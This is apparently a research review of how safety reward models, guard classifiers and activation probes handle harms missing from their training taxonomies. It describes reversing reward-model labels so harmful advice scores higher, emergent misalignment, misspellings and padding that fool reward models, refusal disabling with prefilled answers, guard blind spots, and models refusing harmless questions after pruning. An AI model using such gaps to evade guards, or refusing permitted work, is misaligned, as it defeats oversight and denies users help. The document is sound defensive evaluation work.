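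The evidence for this is indirect. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained an LLM using a reward model that had been trained without helpfulness data. After about 250 training steps, the LLM became evasive and began referring users to human experts. The reward model presumably scored evasive answers highly, although long training can also expose quirks in a reward model that ordinary responses don't.

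A better test includes harmless prompts. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a reward model choose the best of several responses to prompts from WildGuardTest, then counts harmful answers to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless ones. A reward model that favoured refusals would lower the first count but raise the second. The paper reports a favourable balance between the two for its own reward model, but its counts don't separate familiar harms from unfamiliar ones.

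Puri and Prakash found some evidence that tone had little influence on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a public reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. They tested it on pairs of medically sound answers in which one was politer. The model scored the politer answer higher in 40% of pairs, with an average gap of about 1 point. They also gave it 799 pairs of harmful and sound advice, matched for length and hedging. The model scored the sound advice higher in every pair, by an average of 37 points.

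That changed after the researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one counted as better. The model then scored harmful advice above sound advice in 9.5% of test pairs, and in 22% of the medical ones. Puri and Prakash suggest this was because their harmful answers were also more reassuring. None of the 1,000 training pairs rewarded harmful advice, so training the model to prefer politeness was apparently enough to make it misjudge some harmful answers.

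In their main experiment, they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 pairs from one domain, either medical or financial advice, with the labels reversed so that the harmful answer counted as better. They then tested it on domains not used in the fine-tuning, such as law, careers and home repairs.

| Harmful response scored higher | Before fine-tuning | After medical pairs | After financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
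| Seven other advice domains | 0% | 86.0% | 97.3% |
| Relationship advice alone | 0% | 55% | 90% |
| Open-ended questions | 0.5% | 16.9% | 36.9% |

The reversal spread almost completely from one kind of advice to the others, but much less to open-ended questions, such as what the AI would do as ruler of the world. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 85.3% after training on the medical pairs and to 89.8% after training on the financial ones, so the model still ranked most conventional harms correctly. Puri and Prakash conclude that the model had learned something narrower than harmfulness in general, perhaps a preference for plausible bad advice. The pattern resembles that of LEG, the guard model that coped with deleted topics except the one that had no closely related topics in its training data.

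This study is the nearest thing to a held-out category test for reward models, but it tests whether an existing distinction can be reversed, which may be much easier than extending one to a harm the model has never seen. The model could already tell good advice from bad in every domain, possibly because its 26 million training pairs included similar examples. The study also used two reward models from a single developer, and almost all of its results come from single training runs.

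### Automated searches for failures

The tests above start from a researcher's guess about what might mislead a reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to find its own failures. Their method, REFORM, builds a response one token at a time:

1. An LLM trained to give preferred responses proposes several likely next tokens.
2. The reward model scores the text so far with each token added.
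3. The search keeps a token with a low score, with an adjustment meant to keep the text fluent.
4. If the finished response scores below the response that people rejected, the search has found a failure.

The opposite search uses an LLM trained on reversed preferences to generate bad responses that the reward model scores too highly. The researchers apply both searches to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, add the failures to the data with correct labels, and retrain the reward model. For Anthropic's preference data, this increased the training set from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs.

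They then altered test responses by padding them, repeating harmful phrases, or capitalising or misspelling harmful words. These changes reduced the accuracy of ordinary reward models, although the harm stayed the same. The REFORM models were more robust on average, but slightly less robust to capitalisation. With REFORM, accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs per dataset, these differences could be due to chance.

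Reward models thus depend partly on how a harmful word is written. REFORM can reduce this dependence somewhat, but it isn't designed to find missing categories. Both of its LLMs learn what counts as a good or bad response from the same preference data as the reward model. If that data never marks a harm as bad, nothing directs the search to produce it or to count a high score for it as a failure. A search for unlisted harms would need an LLM that produces them and a separate judge that recognises them.

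### Named traits and a general principle

Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, replaces human comparisons with those of an AI judge. The judge reads a principle and two responses and gives the probability that each response is better. A preference model, another name for a reward model, then learns from these judgements. Kundu and colleagues used this method to compare narrow principles with broad ones.

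The trait model learned from principles about five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having an identity. The good-for-humanity models learned from nine broad principles, such as choosing the response that is less risky for humanity in the long run. The "special" good-for-humanity model used the same questions and responses as the trait model, so only the principles differed. The "general" one used 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits.

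All three models had 175 billion parameters. The trait model did best overall on nine datasets about the five traits and closely related ones. The model trained on the broad principles came close on several datasets, but its accuracy was only about 60% on statements about identity, where guessing gives 50%. Kundu and colleagues suggest this is because the link between an AI's sense of identity and the good of humanity is less obvious.

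The models were also tested on 500 pairs of responses involving conventional harms, which their training questions did not target. Four crowdworkers had agreed on which response in each pair was more harmless. The trait model was more accurate than a preference model trained only on helpfulness, so something it had learned about power and self-preservation helped it judge conventional harms. It was less accurate than a model trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. Larger trait models were better at recognising the named traits but less accurate on conventional harms, which suggests that they had learned the traits more narrowly.

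Both good-for-humanity models beat the trait model on this test. The special version differed from the trait model only in its principles, so its improvement must come from them. The general version also beat the model trained on human judgements of harmlessness. These results are good evidence that broad labels help a reward model with harms that its training questions did not cover.

The judge had learned from general text what people consider bad for humanity, and the preference model learned some of this from the judge's labels, so it may not have worked out the new harms for itself. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal commentary on this work, points out that the meaning of such a principle comes from the judge's training data and may carry that data's biases. A harm that people seldom write about could still be missing, and the gap would be harder to notice without a list of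 categories.

Performance on the traits jumped as models grew from 52 to 175 billion parameters, and the broad principles worked for the traits only at the larger size, though smaller good-for-humanity models were fairly good at judging conventional harms. These models date from 2023, so the exact sizes are a poor guide to current models.

### Written principles and benchmark scores

The preference models of Kundu and colleagues score responses without a principle in their input. The principles influenced the training labels, so changing a principle means relabeling and retraining. The AI judge is given a principle each time, so it could serve as a reward model that takes written principles. To cover a new harm, a developer would add a principle to the judge's prompt. However, the comparison between traits and humanity measures only the trained preference models, so it doesn't show how well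 the judge would apply a principle about an unfamiliar harm. The same question applies to guard models that take a written policy.

*RMGAP* (2026) tests a related ability by checking whether a reward model follows the preference in the prompt instead of always favouring one style. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles and, for each response, three prompts worded to make that style the right choice. The prompts in its safety section come from XSTest and FalseReject, and the responses differ in style, so a good score there doesn't show that a reward model can apply a new rule about harm.

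A single safety score can hide a failure in one category, even on benchmarks that test harm. After fine-tuning on financial pairs, Puri and Prakash's reward model preferred harmful advice in 97.3% of pairs from the other domains, yet it scored 89.8% on the safety part of RewardBench 2. Its overall score was 79.0%, compared with 77.9% for an unmodified reward model from the same developer, so someone choosing between the two by overall score would have picked the model that preferred harmful advice.

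### Why a trained LLM is not a measurement of its reward model

Many studies train an LLM with a reward or cost model and then test the LLM on a new set of harmful requests. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trains on BeaverTails, tests on HarmBench, and reports safer responses there than with ordinary Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF limits the average cost, while the new method compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference LLM. Because the methods differ in how they use the costs, an LLM's HarmBench result can improve without any improvement in the cost model. The LLM may also use its own general knowledge to refuse an unfamiliar request that its cost model would have scored as safe.

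The same caution applies to *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), which measures LLMs' own responses. It trains the LLMs on a narrow set of harms and tests them on HarmBench categories left out of training, such as chemical and biological harm after training on harassment. It excludes copyright because even fully safety-trained models did badly on it, possibly for lack of decent training examples. Copyright was also the topic on which LEG failed.

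*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) relates a safety judge's mistakes to what an LLM learns from it. Two other judges, which don't contribute to the reward, score the LLM's responses during training. The passed-harm rate is the share of all responses to harmful prompts that are both harmful and passed by the training judge.

If 200 of 1,000 responses are harmful early in training and the judge misses 40 of them, the passed-harm rate is 4%. If only 50 of 1,000 are harmful later and the judge misses 30, the rate falls to 3%, even though the judge now misses 60% of the harmful responses instead of 20%. The study calls this concentration. If the judge missed 60 harmful responses late in training, the rate would rise to 6%, and the LLM would have moved towards harms that the judge can't detect, which the study calls escape. The measure works only if the outside judges recognise the harm. If all the judges'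 taxonomies share the same gap, the measured passed-harm rate will be too low.

### The missing experiment

No published held-out category test of a safety reward model seems to be free of these complications. Researchers could use the BeaverTails categories to run one. They could start from a language model with no preference training, choose one harm that closely resembles several others on the list, such as discrimination, and one that closely resembles few, such as privacy violations, and train several cost models for each.

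| Version | Comparisons involving the harm | Safe/unsafe labels for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | Kept | Correct |
| Category deleted | Removed | Removed |
| Ranking only | Kept | Removed |
| Category unlisted | Kept | "Safe", unless another category applies |
| Size control | Kept, with an equal number of other pairs removed at random | Correct |

The "category unlisted" version simulates a taxonomy that omits a harm that still appears in the data. Comparing it with the "ranking only" version would show how much damage the false "safe" labels do.

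The two responses in each test pair should match in length and tone, and neither should be a refusal, so that the cost model can't rely on those features. Another set should pair useful answers to harmless questions on the same subject with needless refusals. For each version, researchers would report ranking accuracy, AUC and the share of harmful responses with a cost above zero, over several training runs. If only that share fell sharply, it would suggest a misplaced threshold. If ranking accuracy also fell to about 50%, only new data or a different kind of judge would help.

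## Evidence from inside the models

LEG, the small guard model from the category-removal experiment, still caught fraud, violence and disinformation when trained without examples of them. This may be because language models represent different harms in similar ways, so training on some harms helps a model detect others. Researchers look for this shared representation in a model's weights, which stay fixed after training, and in its activations, which change with each text.

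### Pruning with one category, testing on another

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* pruned an LLM's weights using requests from one harm category, then measured whether the model could still produce harmful text in a second category that did not overlap with the first.

To choose the weights, the researchers disabled the LLM's refusals and collected its harmful answers. They then gave each weight W a score:

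I = W × ∂L/∂W

L is the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer, which is low when the LLM gives that answer a high probability. Setting W to zero changes L by roughly −I. If W is 0.5 and ∂L/∂W is −0.2, then I is −0.1, and removing the weight raises L by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer less likely. The researchers averaged each weight's scores over many answers and picked the weights with the most negative averages, excluding any that also had a large effect on ordinary instructions.

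This left between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

The test covered malware, physical harm, hate speech, privacy violations and adult content. An automated grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how willingly and specifically the LLM met the harmful request. The researchers disabled refusals and supplied the first words of a compliant answer to measure what the LLM could do rather than what it would refuse.

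Pruning weights chosen with one category of harmful requests substantially reduced harmful answers in the others, for almost every pair. Weights chosen with malware requests, for instance, also mattered for hate speech and adult content. The weights for different harms overlapped considerably but had almost no overlap with the weights for trivia questions. Pruning didn't completely remove the ability to give harmful answers, however. Even when the researchers chose weights using all the harmful requests together, Llama-3.1-8B's average score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35.

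This is good evidence that familiar harms rely on some of the same weights. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar harms, because the test category was missing only from the pruning data. Developers routinely train chat LLMs to refuse all five of these harms, and that training may group them together. The researchers compared successive training stages in one series of OLMo models, with refusals disabled and pruning limited so that trivia accuracy fell by at most 10 points. Pruning cut harmfulness by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and by 94.1% after the preference training that followed. If preference training concentrates harmful generation in a few weights, a harm absent from that training may not depend on those weights.

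Bad advice seems to be partly separate from conventional harms inside models. Fine-tuning an LLM on bad medical or financial advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. Pruning the weights for conventional harms did little to prevent this, but pruning weights chosen using the bad advice worked much better. Similarly, Puri and Prakash's reward model learned to prefer bad advice in many domains but still ranked most conventional harms correctly.

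### Producing harm and detecting it

A guard model has to recognise harmful text, and recognising it may not depend on the same weights as writing it. The pruning study tested this by asking LLMs whether a request was harmful, before and after removing the weights for harmful generation.

| Requests called harmful | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests | 99% | 100% |
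| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless requests | 2% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmful requests | 99% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmless requests | 0% | 8% |

The researchers conclude that detection stayed largely intact. That is fair for harmful requests, but a guard that flagged 32% of harmless ones would be of little use. The pruned Llama also refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%, so pruning seems to have made it more cautious in general. (The pruned models often refused even to say whether a request was harmful. For the figures in the table, the researchers supplied the opening words of the answer.)

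They also selected weights for detection, which barely overlapped with the weights for generation. In Qwen, removing the detection weights cut the share of harmful requests recognised from 99% to zero, but accuracy on general language benchmarks also fell, from 66% to 51%. In Llama, the researchers found no way to remove detection without severely damaging the model's other abilities.

The evidence that harm categories share weights therefore concerns generating harmful content, whereas guard models detect it. The study does not test whether recognising malware and recognising hate speech depend on the same weights.

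### One direction or many

Activations offer more direct evidence about detection. Small probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) detected harm from activations with an F1 of 83% on BeaverTails, 84% on AEGIS2.0 and 99% on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, so activations clearly contain some information about harm. A linear probe's learned weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a text scores highly if its activations lie far along that direction. If probes for different harms learn nearly the same direction, a probe for one harm should also detect the others.

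Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 probes on a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, each for one narrow harm such as employment scams or weapons. They then calculated how many independent directions it takes to describe all 55. This number, the effective rank, is the smallest m for which

(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

where σ₁ to σ₅₅ are the sizes of the independent components, largest first. If there were only three components, with sizes 10, 2 and 1, the first would account for 100/105, or about 95.2%, and the effective rank would be 1. For the real probes it was 1 in every layer of the LLM except the second-to-last.

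This looks like a general direction for harm, though the experiment's design may have helped produce it. Each of the 55 probes had its own 10 harmful prompts, but all used the same 10 harmless ones, so any quirk of the harmless prompts could influence every direction. When the researchers ranked words by how strongly they triggered each probe, the weapons and data-theft probes shared nine of their top ten, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "precise". These words have little to do with either harm and sound more like news reports.

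The combined probes also did poorly on new data. Shah and colleagues used the highest of the 55 scores for each prompt to distinguish harmful requests in HarmBench from harmless maths problems. Average accuracy was 65% (guessing would give 50%), compared with 90% for the separate probes on their original data. New probes still worked well after the researchers removed each original probe's direction from the activations, so one direction can't hold all the information about a harm.

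A more direct test, which Shah and colleagues did not run, would apply the weapons probe to data theft and the data-theft probe to weapons, with different harmless prompts for each. If the two harms share a direction, each probe should do almost as well on the other probe's harm as on its own.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Some of the apparent sharing may come from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined activations at two points in the input. At the last word of the user's request, harmful requests clustered together, including those the LLM went on to answer. At the end of the input, after the markers that close the user's turn, requests clustered by whether the LLM would refuse them.

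The researchers then changed the activations to check that harmfulness and refusal were separate signals. They asked LLMs whether harmless requests, such as how to turn off the lights, could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, but pushing them along the refusal direction did not.

The harmfulness directions differed more between risk categories than the refusal directions did. A probe that reads the end of the input may therefore seem to detect harm in general when it is mostly detecting an upcoming refusal. Such a probe would miss harmful requests that the LLM answers, and the LLM is likely to answer requests involving harms that its safety training omitted. Separate harmfulness directions would also fit LEG's results if the directions for related harms lie close together and the direction for copyright lies farther away,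 but Zhao and colleagues did not study LEG.

### Signals across layers

An LLM processes text through a series of layers, often 32 or more. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, built a detector called HERALD that follows a harm signal through all of them. For each layer l, it uses labeled prompts to find the direction vₗ that best separates harmful from harmless ones. It then measures how closely the activations hₗ at the end of a new prompt align with that direction:

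pₗ = cos(hₗ, vₗ)

HERALD summarises these values with seven features, including the final value, the share of steps at which the value rises, and the first layer where it passes a threshold. A tiny neural network uses these features to classify the prompt. In Mohammad and Bayazıt's data, the values for harmful prompts tended to rise through the layers, while those for harmless prompts stayed flat or fluctuated.

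HERALD was trained on WildGuardMix and compared with four guard models on eight benchmarks. The averages below are recalculated from the eight scores in the paper.

| Detector | Average F1 | F1 on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| HERALD using OLMo2-7B | 89.4 | 98.4 |
| HERALD using Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 95.8 |
| HERALD using Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 94.3 |
| HERALD using Qwen3-8B | 84.7 | 92.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.3 | 96.4 |
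| ShieldGemma-2 | 84.4 | 96.9 |
| Aegis guard | 78.0 | 66.1 |
| MD-Judge | 71.4 | 58.3 |

Llama Guard 3's eight scores average 90.3, but Mohammad and Bayazıt report an average of 87.8, which would put it behind the best version of HERALD. Their figures show HERALD beating every guard on WildJailbreak only when it uses OLMo2, although they claim it does so whichever LLM it uses. Still, this small detector performs nearly as well as a guard with 8 billion parameters, although it needs access to the activations of an LLM that is already running.

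Its average F1 was still between 77 and 80 when random directions replaced the learned ones, so its success doesn't depend entirely on finding a direction for harm. Harmful and harmless prompts in these datasets apparently differ in many ways, some of which may be stylistic.

HERALD scored lower on unfamiliar datasets but still outperformed two simpler detectors that also read activations. The OLMo2 version's F1 on HarmBench was 88.6 after training only on AEGIS, compared with 97.4 after training on WildGuardMix. Its F1 on AEGIS was 85.2 after training only on HarmBench, instead of 88.7. No experiment removed a harm category from the training data.

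The closest evidence compares how the signal behaves for different harms. In the Llama version, it rose at 81% of steps for violence, 75% for hate speech and 58% for social stereotypes, against 49% for harmless prompts. It passed the threshold at layer 9 for violence but not until about layer 19 for stereotypes. If one direction fits some known harms this poorly, it may also fit an unlisted harm poorly, especially a subtle one.

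HERALD reads the end of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. When Mohammad and Bayazıt removed HERALD's direction from the Llama model at the layer where the signal rose fastest, refusals of jailbreaks fell from 94.5% to 61%. The direction therefore influences refusals, and HERALD may be detecting refusal as well as harm.

Other probes did much worse on new data. Those in *False Sense of Security* (2025) were more than 98% accurate on familiar datasets, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar ones. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns, which agrees with Fomin's finding that some of a probe's features track the dataset. Probes can also raise too many false alarms, as in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), where they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts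 that sounded harmful.

### From a chat LLM to a guard or reward model

Most of these experiments used chat LLMs, whereas guard and reward models are usually LLMs that developers have trained further to label or score text. That training could weaken a harm signal or leave it unused.

The signal can survive some kinds of further training. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes trained on a base model (an LLM before chat training) had a similar AUC on a chat model and a reasoning model derived from it, even though the direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. Transfer the other way was weaker in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), where probes trained on chat models had an AUC of only 0.70 to 0.72 on the corresponding base models. This may be because chat training adds signals, such as refusal, that the base model lacks. The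 results may also differ because the second paper's probes classify responses rather than requests.

A model can also retain an internal signal of harmfulness without acting on it. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning LLMs to accept harmful requests barely changed this signal, even though the LLMs now complied. They used the signal to build a detector that matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 on several kinds of jailbreak. A guard trained on a fixed list of harms might likewise contain information about an unlisted harm and still label it safe, particularly if its training data included examples of that harm marked "safe".

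Researchers could test whether a guard model detects a harm missing from its training through a signal shared with other harms. They would train a guard without one harm category, find a harm direction in its activations using the other categories, remove that direction, and measure recall on the missing category. If recall fell much further than after removing a random direction, the guard was using a shared signal. The same test would work for a reward model, with ranking accuracy in place of recall.

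A guard that used such a signal would still need something more to follow a particular policy, because a general harm score depends only on the text, while the correct verdict also depends on the policy's rules. Suppose one response insults a named person for their politics, and another reveals a stranger's bank details. ShieldGemma's definitions would prohibit the insult and allow the disclosure, while the MLCommons taxonomy would do the reverse. Any threshold that flags the lower-scoring response also flags the higher-scoring one, so the score can't match both policies, even with a different threshold for each.

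## Benchmarks built on another taxonomy

A cross-taxonomy test scores a guard model on data labelled under a taxonomy other than the one it was trained on. Such tests are easy to run because most public benchmarks come with their own list of harms. The results are hard to interpret because, when the guard and the benchmark disagree, the guard may have missed a harm or the two policies may differ on what counts as harmful.

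### Missed harms and policy differences

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, give an example in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Their guard, from Meta, covers theft under criminal planning, and the MLCommons taxonomy covers it under nonviolent crimes. If a guard trained on the MLCommons taxonomy classified the reply as safe, it would have missed a harm that both taxonomies include.

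Policies can differ on self-harm, for example. When someone expresses an intent to harm themselves, Llama Guard's guidelines treat any reply that doesn't link to health resources as inappropriate, even a supportive one. OpenAI's definition of self-harm covers only graphic descriptions and expressions of support for self-harm. Suppose a chatbot replies, "I'm so sorry you feel this way. I'm here to listen." A guard that follows OpenAI's definition should classify this reply as safe, but a test built on Llama Guard's labels would count that as a missed violation.

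When a harm is unlisted, it is harder to decide whether a classifier has made an error. OpenAI's categories don't include theft, so its classifier would be consistent with its policy if it passed the tiger reply. An operator who wanted to block advice on theft would still consider that a failure.

Labelling each test item under both the benchmark's policy and the guard's would separate these cases. Suppose a benchmark marks 100 items unsafe and a guard flags 60 of them, a recall of 0.60. Annotators then find that the guard's own policy allows 30 of the 100, and that the guard flagged none of those 30. Its recall on the 70 items that both policies forbid is therefore 60/70, or about 0.86. The other 30 items show how it handles harms outside its taxonomy. If the guard accepts a policy as input, researchers can also give it the benchmark's definitions and retest it on those 30 items. They would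 also need harmless items to count false alarms.

### OpenAI's moderation classifier

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison across taxonomies in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They built a classifier for OpenAI that scores a text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and separately for severe forms of the first three. They compared it with Google's Perspective API, which detects toxic comments.

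The measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. It is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and recall rises from 0 to 1. Random scores give an AUPRC close to the share of unsafe items in the test set, so a value of 0.3 is poor if 30% of the items are unsafe but good if only 1% are.

| Test data | Category | Perspective API | OpenAI's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
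| OpenAI's test set | Hate | 0.691 | 0.797 |
| OpenAI's test set | Violence | 0.520 | 0.737 |
| Jigsaw comments | Insult | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| Jigsaw comments | Threat | 0.749 | 0.614 (approximate match) |
| TweetEval | Hate | 0.596 | 0.647 |
| Stormfront posts | Hate | 0.875 | 0.905 |

Perspective and OpenAI's classifier each mostly did better on data that matched their own taxonomy. Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, did better on four of the five Jigsaw categories, even though OpenAI's training data included half of Jigsaw's training set. OpenAI's classifier did better on hate speech from two outside sources, so matching labels don't explain all of the results.

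Markov and colleagues had to pair the categories by hand. OpenAI's taxonomy has nothing equivalent to "toxic", and Perspective has no category for self-harm. Markov and colleagues marked the doubtful pairs as approximate. A low score on one of these pairs could be due to either a poor match between the categories or a poor classifier.

Markov and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on public data did badly on OpenAI's real traffic. With about 90,000 public examples, the AUPRC for self-harm was 0.063. It rose to 0.621 after they added 69,000 synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled examples from the traffic. They blame both the different taxonomies and the different kinds of text, since prompts from real traffic were usually much longer, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

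### Llama Guard's scoring methods

Llama Guard's taxonomy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Inan and colleagues decided against pairing categories by hand, because some have no counterpart and others set a different bar for what is allowed. They used three scoring methods instead:

- Any category: the overall score is the highest of the classifier's category scores. A text that gets 0.1 for hate and 0.8 for violence scores 0.8, even if the benchmark calls it harassment.
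- One category against all: the prompt gives the guard a single category from the benchmark. Only items in that category count as unsafe, and everything else counts as safe, including other kinds of harm.
- One category against benign: the researchers remove the other harmful items from the test, leaving the chosen category and the harmless items. They used this for classifiers whose categories are fixed.

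Suppose a test set has 10 harassing texts, 10 hateful texts and 80 harmless ones, and a classifier flags all 20 harmful texts and 5 harmless ones. When harassment is tested against everything else, precision is 10/25, or 0.40. When it is tested against harmless texts alone, precision is 10/15, or 0.67. The second figure is higher because the hateful texts are left out, so confusing harassment with hate doesn't lower the score. Inan and colleagues warn that the second method can give optimistic results.

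They used it to test OpenAI's moderation API and Perspective on Llama Guard's own data. The scores below are for prompts. The chance scores are calculated from the number of prompts in each category, assuming the test set has the same proportions as the full dataset.

| Llama Guard category | Chance | OpenAI API | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal weapons | 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.054 |
| Controlled substances | 0.07 | 0.085 | 0.110 |
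| Criminal planning | 0.35 | 0.596 | 0.534 |
| Self-harm | 0.01 | 0.417 | 0.107 |
| Violence and hate | 0.19 | 0.666 | 0.578 |

Neither tool had a category for weapons or drugs, and both did little better than chance on them, so a different threshold wouldn't have helped much. They did better on criminal planning, which they also had no category for, possibly because crimes such as kidnapping and arson resemble violence. LEG, the small guard from the category-removal experiment, showed a similar pattern.

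These results are unusually informative because they come from single categories. They don't prove that either tool was faulty, since neither developer set out to detect drug requests. Current guards built on LLMs are much larger than either tool and might do better.

### Giving Llama Guard the benchmark's categories

Llama Guard takes its categories from the prompt, although it was trained on only one taxonomy. To teach it to judge only by the categories listed in the prompt, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted categories that a training example didn't violate. At other times they deleted every category the example violated and changed its label to "safe".

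They then tested it on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which has 1,680 examples, using three versions of the prompt.

| Classifier and prompt | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with its own categories | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories, descriptions and examples | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 0.856 |

The examples, two to four per category, included harmless texts that came close to breaking the rules. With these examples, Llama Guard beat OpenAI's classifier on OpenAI's own data. But it had scored 0.837 before it was given any of OpenAI's categories, mainly because both taxonomies cover hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Adding the category names raised the score by only 0.010, and the paper gives no margin of error.

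Llama Guard scored lower on individual categories than overall because it often recognised a text as harmful but put it in the wrong category. Its taxonomy has no specific guidance on harassment and combines hate and violence, while OpenAI's separates hate, threatening hate and violence.

Training on one taxonomy also made it easier to learn another. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on ToxicChat, the dataset of real chatbot prompts, and compared it with the Llama 2 model it was based on. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the ToxicChat training data to match Llama 2 trained on all of it. This is useful to a developer who already has examples of a new harm, but it is weaker evidence of how a guard would judge a harm without any examples to train on.

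### RSafe on WildGuardTest

Zheng and colleagues designed RSafe to reason about the categories in its prompt before giving a verdict. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, and trained it on about 10,000 examples from public datasets, including AEGIS, BeaverTails and ToxicChat.

For each example, the model wrote four answers, each an explanation ending in "safe" or "unsafe". An answer received a reward of α for using the required format and 1 − α for the correct verdict. Training favoured answers that scored above the average of the four. If α is 0.2 and three of four well-formed answers are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, with an average of 0.8, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong one less likely. The reward does not depend on whether the explanation is sound.

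Zheng and colleagues tested RSafe on WildGuardTest, the test set from WildGuardMix, which they had left out of training. The test set includes harmful and harmless examples of both ordinary prompts and adversarial prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. They ran RSafe once with its default 18 categories and once with WildGuard's categories.

| Guard | Overall F1 | Harmful ordinary prompts flagged | Harmful adversarial prompts flagged | Harmless ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless adversarial prompts flagged |
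|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.482 | 43% | 19% | 2% | under 1% |
| Llama Guard 8B | 0.772 | 80% | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| RSafe, default categories | 0.772 | 77% | 52% | 4% | 3% |
| RSafe, WildGuard's categories | 0.823 | 87% | 62% | 5% | 8% |

The percentages are approximate because they are calculated from the accuracy, F1 and number of prompts in each group. WildGuard's categories raised RSafe's recall by about 10 percentage points on both kinds of prompt. They also roughly tripled its false alarms on harmless adversarial prompts, an increase that the F1 scores don't show.

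Zheng and colleagues present this as a test of emerging harm categories. However, WildGuardTest differs from RSafe's training data in its sources, writing style and adversarial prompts as well as its taxonomy. Many of its harms, such as violence and hate speech, are familiar. The overall F1 combines all of these, so it can't show how RSafe handled a new category. RSafe's recall differs by about 25 points between ordinary and adversarial prompts, which suggests that phrasing matters a great deal.

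The categories may not have been new to RSafe, since its default prompt already lists privacy, intellectual property, and misinformation. Yet Zheng and colleagues attribute two of its errors, one about private information and one about false claims, to the absence of those categories from its default list. The improvement may instead come from wording that matches the benchmark more closely.

In the privacy example, the user asks for the home address of Clark Kent, Superman's alter ego. WildGuardTest labels this a harmful request for private information. With the default list, RSafe reasoned that the character was fictional and found no violation. With WildGuard's categories, it classified the prompt as unsafe, which the benchmark counts as correct. Most operators would probably prefer the reasoning RSafe gave with the default list.

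The comparison with other guards is also uneven, because only RSafe received WildGuard's categories. Llama Guard also takes its categories from the prompt and might have improved in the same way. With their standard categories, RSafe and Llama Guard had the same F1.

A fairer experiment would use ordinary prompts from one dataset and separate the harms that each guard's training covered from those it didn't. Researchers would give every guard the same definitions, then delete the definition of one harm missing from its training and measure the change in recall and false alarms.

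### Roblox's platform rules

Roblox, an online gaming platform with many young users, has rules that go well beyond conventional harms. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe 25 categories, including romantic content, political figures, requests for donations, and attempts to direct users to other platforms. They note that dating content may be acceptable in a product for adults but not in one for children. A guard that passes a harmless message about a date may therefore be correctly following its own policy.

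The RobloxGuard-Eval benchmark has 2,872 pairs of prompts and responses written by people trying to make an LLM break the rules. Three policy experts labelled each response, and at least two had to agree on a label. They found violations in 892 pairs. The categories are very uneven in size, with 124 examples of illegal and regulated goods but only one of intellectual property.

| Guard | F1 on BeaverTails | F1 on RobloxGuard-Eval |
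|---|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 87.3% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 66.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 84.8% | 55.5% |
| BingoGuard | 86.4% | 25.9% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.7% | 3.5% |

Three of these guards did worse on RobloxGuard-Eval than a guard that flagged every response, which would get an F1 of about 47%. If Llama Guard 3 raised no false alarms, its score means it caught only about 16 of the 892 violations.

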